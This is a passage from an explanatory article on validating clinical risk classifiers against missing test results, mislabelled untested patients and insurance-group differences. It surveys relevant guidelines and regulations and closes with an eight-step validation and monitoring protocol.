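|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo, a pretrained model for tables | 0.0694 | 0.0720 | 0.0711 | 0.0753 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0699 | 0.0737 | 0.0723 | 0.0773 |
| XGBoost with grouped symptoms | 0.0710 | 0.0741 | 0.0729 | 0.0770 |
| XGBoost without them | 0.0717 | 0.0760 | 0.0742 | 0.0808 |

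No model was far ahead of the average risk to begin with, so even small differences matter. Logistic regression lost 19% of its advantage over that baseline when 30% of the values were missing at random. It lost 37% when the same share was missing but positive findings, such as swollen glands, were more likely to be missing. Testing only random deletion would have revealed about half of that loss. Logistic regression also beat the better XGBoost model under training conditions but fell just behind it in the last column.

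Alzahrani invented the links between symptoms, disease and missingness, so these percentages don't predict what would happen in a clinic. The last mechanism is the reverse of a common one in hospitals, where doctors tend to skip tests in patients who look well. The calibration table covers only the training conditions, so the published tables don't show whether the stated risks became too high or too low under other conditions.

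### When untested patients count as healthy

All these designs compare predictions with a diagnosis, but the diagnosis may depend on a test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that many developers label patients from test results in the health record and count untested patients as healthy. Many definitions of sepsis do this automatically. Developers include untested patients because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else.

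The paper uses "disparate censorship" to mean a difference in testing rates between patient groups. Undertesting is the narrower case in which one group gets fewer tests than another at the same risk of disease. If undertesting leaves more cases undiagnosed in one group, that group's records contain more wrong labels.

Wrong labels can make validation reward underdiagnosis. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Doctors test and diagnose 80 of the ill patients in the first group and 50 in the second, and the record counts the rest as healthy. One classifier flags all 100 ill patients in each group. Another flags only the patients whom doctors diagnosed. Validation against the record would score the second classifier higher, even though it misses 20 ill patients in the first group and 50 in the second.

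| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all ill patients: recorded false alarms | 20 | 50 |
| Flags all ill patients: true false alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Flags diagnosed patients only: recorded sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Flags diagnosed patients only: true sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

Judged against the records, the second classifier makes no errors and the first raises 70 false alarms. Calibration has the same problem. A correct average risk of 10% in the second group would be twice the recorded rate of 5%. A developer who lowered it to match would halve the risks shown to the patients who already get too few tests.

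Chang and colleagues didn't test this directly. In their simulations, they trained models on the faulty labels but scored them against the true ones, which are known only in a simulation. Undertesting didn't always cause a gap in AUC between two groups. If the groups had the same mix of features and the same link between features and disease, no gap was expected. If one group had a higher risk, undertesting that group widened the gap, while undertesting the lower-risk group raised it to 0.01 at most.

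The result for the lower-risk group assumes that doctors always test the highest-risk patients first. The missed cases are then the ones with the lowest risk, and the model still learns to rank patients correctly by risk. But its predicted risks will tend to be too low if the labels miss many cases.

The same group acknowledges in its 2024 study of emergency visits that nobody can measure the full gap on real records without better diagnoses. The group also warns there that restricting the data to tested patients may discard most of it.

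Alzahrani's appendix gives some idea of how much imperfect test results and selective testing can worsen a classifier's predictions. A logistic regression trained on the true cause of each simulated sore throat had a Brier score of 0.0699. Trained on the results of an imperfect throat test for everyone, it scored 0.0736. Trained on only the third of patients whom the simulation selected for testing, it scored 0.0763. The last model was trained on fewer patients as well as a selected group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sample size from that of selection. The experiment left untested patients out of that model's training data instead of counting them as healthy.

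The safest way to validate a classifier is to label untested patients as unknown and then find out the diagnosis for some of them. At the earlier hospital, testing a random tenth of the 740 untested patients would find, on average, two of the 20 who are ill, too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers could instead test every untested patient with a high predicted risk and a random tenth of the others, then count each patient in that tenth as ten. Searching the record for later diagnoses is cheaper but misses patients who go to another hospital.

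### Comparing insurance groups

Insurance affects which results are missing, so validation should check whether the classifier works for each insurance group. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Chen and colleagues that compared error rates in predicting deaths in intensive care and psychiatric readmissions by race, gender and insurance type.

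The hospital ranks everyone in one list, so a separate AUC for each group isn't enough. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens also use a cross-group AUC, the probability that an ill patient from one group ranks above a healthy patient from the other. This matters in the clinic where half of the 1,000 patients have no coverage for the test, because the model gives tested patients a predicted risk of 30.8% and everyone else 2.7%. Ties count as half in the AUC.

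| Ill patient | Healthy patient | Probability that the ill patient ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Covered | 0.80 |
| Not covered | Not covered | 0.50 |
| Covered | Not covered | 0.90 |
| Not covered | Covered | 0.40 |

The overall AUC is 0.65, the average of the four. It doesn't show that an ill patient without coverage is more likely to rank below than above a healthy patient with coverage. If the clinic gave its earliest appointments to the highest-ranked patients, who got them would often depend on coverage.

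### What guidelines and laws ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, recommends that researchers describe how they handled missing data, report performance in important subgroups, and explain how users should assess and handle inputs that are unavailable or of poor quality. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, includes questions about whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately and whether the features would be available when the model is used. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum performance for incomplete panels, so a study can follow TRIPOD+AI and still describe a classifier that fails when one test result is missing.

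For studies with data from several hospitals, Debray and colleagues' checklist of 19 items also asks for differences in performance between them.

The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2022, updated in January 2026, on which clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. It recommends that software show doctors when inputs are missing, corrupted or unexpected, so that they can judge a recommendation for themselves. The guidance isn't binding, but the agency's 2024 order for sepsis software includes a binding requirement to analyse missing inputs.

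Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Makers can achieve this through, for example, backup and fail-safe plans, and they must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't mention missing test results, but it seems to cover a broken analyser or a failed data connection.

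These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law moved the start dates for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

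### A validation protocol

The steps below put the tests in an order that finds cheap problems first.

1. **Fix the software's behaviour.** Write down what it does for every missing result, including when it declines to predict, and use the same rules in every later step.
2. **Count the gaps at the intended site.** Use the site's own records, with time stamps, to list which results are missing at the moment of prediction, for which patients and, where possible, why.
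3. **Check the diagnoses.** Mark untested patients as unknown and obtain diagnoses for a sample of them from every insurance group.
4. **Validate internally.** Repeat the whole model-building process in each bootstrap sample, including the imputation.
5. **Stress the classifier.** Remove blocks of results by cause, replay real patterns, dilute whole samples and swap tubes. Decide in advance how much loss of performance is acceptable. Worst-case deletion is worth adding if nobody knows how results will go missing.
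6. **Validate externally.** Choose sites with different equipment, insurers and ordering habits, and report each site separately.
7. **Run silently.** Compare the results that the classifier received with those in the patient's record, then compare its predictions with later diagnoses.
8. **Monitor in use.** Track missingness patterns every week, and discrimination and calibration as diagnoses arrive.

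Steps 4 to 7 should each produce a table in the same format, with a row for every common missingness pattern and every insurance group. Each row should give the number of patients, the number who are ill, the AUC, the average predicted risk beside the observed rate, and the sensitivity at the hospital's threshold, all with confidence intervals. It should also give the share of patients who received no prediction, because a classifier can appear accurate if it makes no predictions for the patients it handles badly. Rare patterns can share a row if they lack the same important test. The table should mark any row that has too few ill patients to judge, rather than include those patients only in the total.

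Monitoring which tests are missing is quick because it doesn't require diagnoses. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a week and test A is usually missing for 100 of them. Chance alone would rarely raise that number above about 130, so a higher count is a reason to look for a broken machine or a new coverage rule.

The hospital should make the same count for each insurer. If a small insurer with 20 patients a week stops paying for test A, the total number of patients without a test A result rises only from 100 to 118, which looks like chance. Among that insurer's own patients, it rises from 2 to 20. The hospital can then switch those patients to a model that doesn't use test A, or have the software decline to classify them and tell the doctor why, while the hospital collects enough diagnoses to check calibration for those patients.
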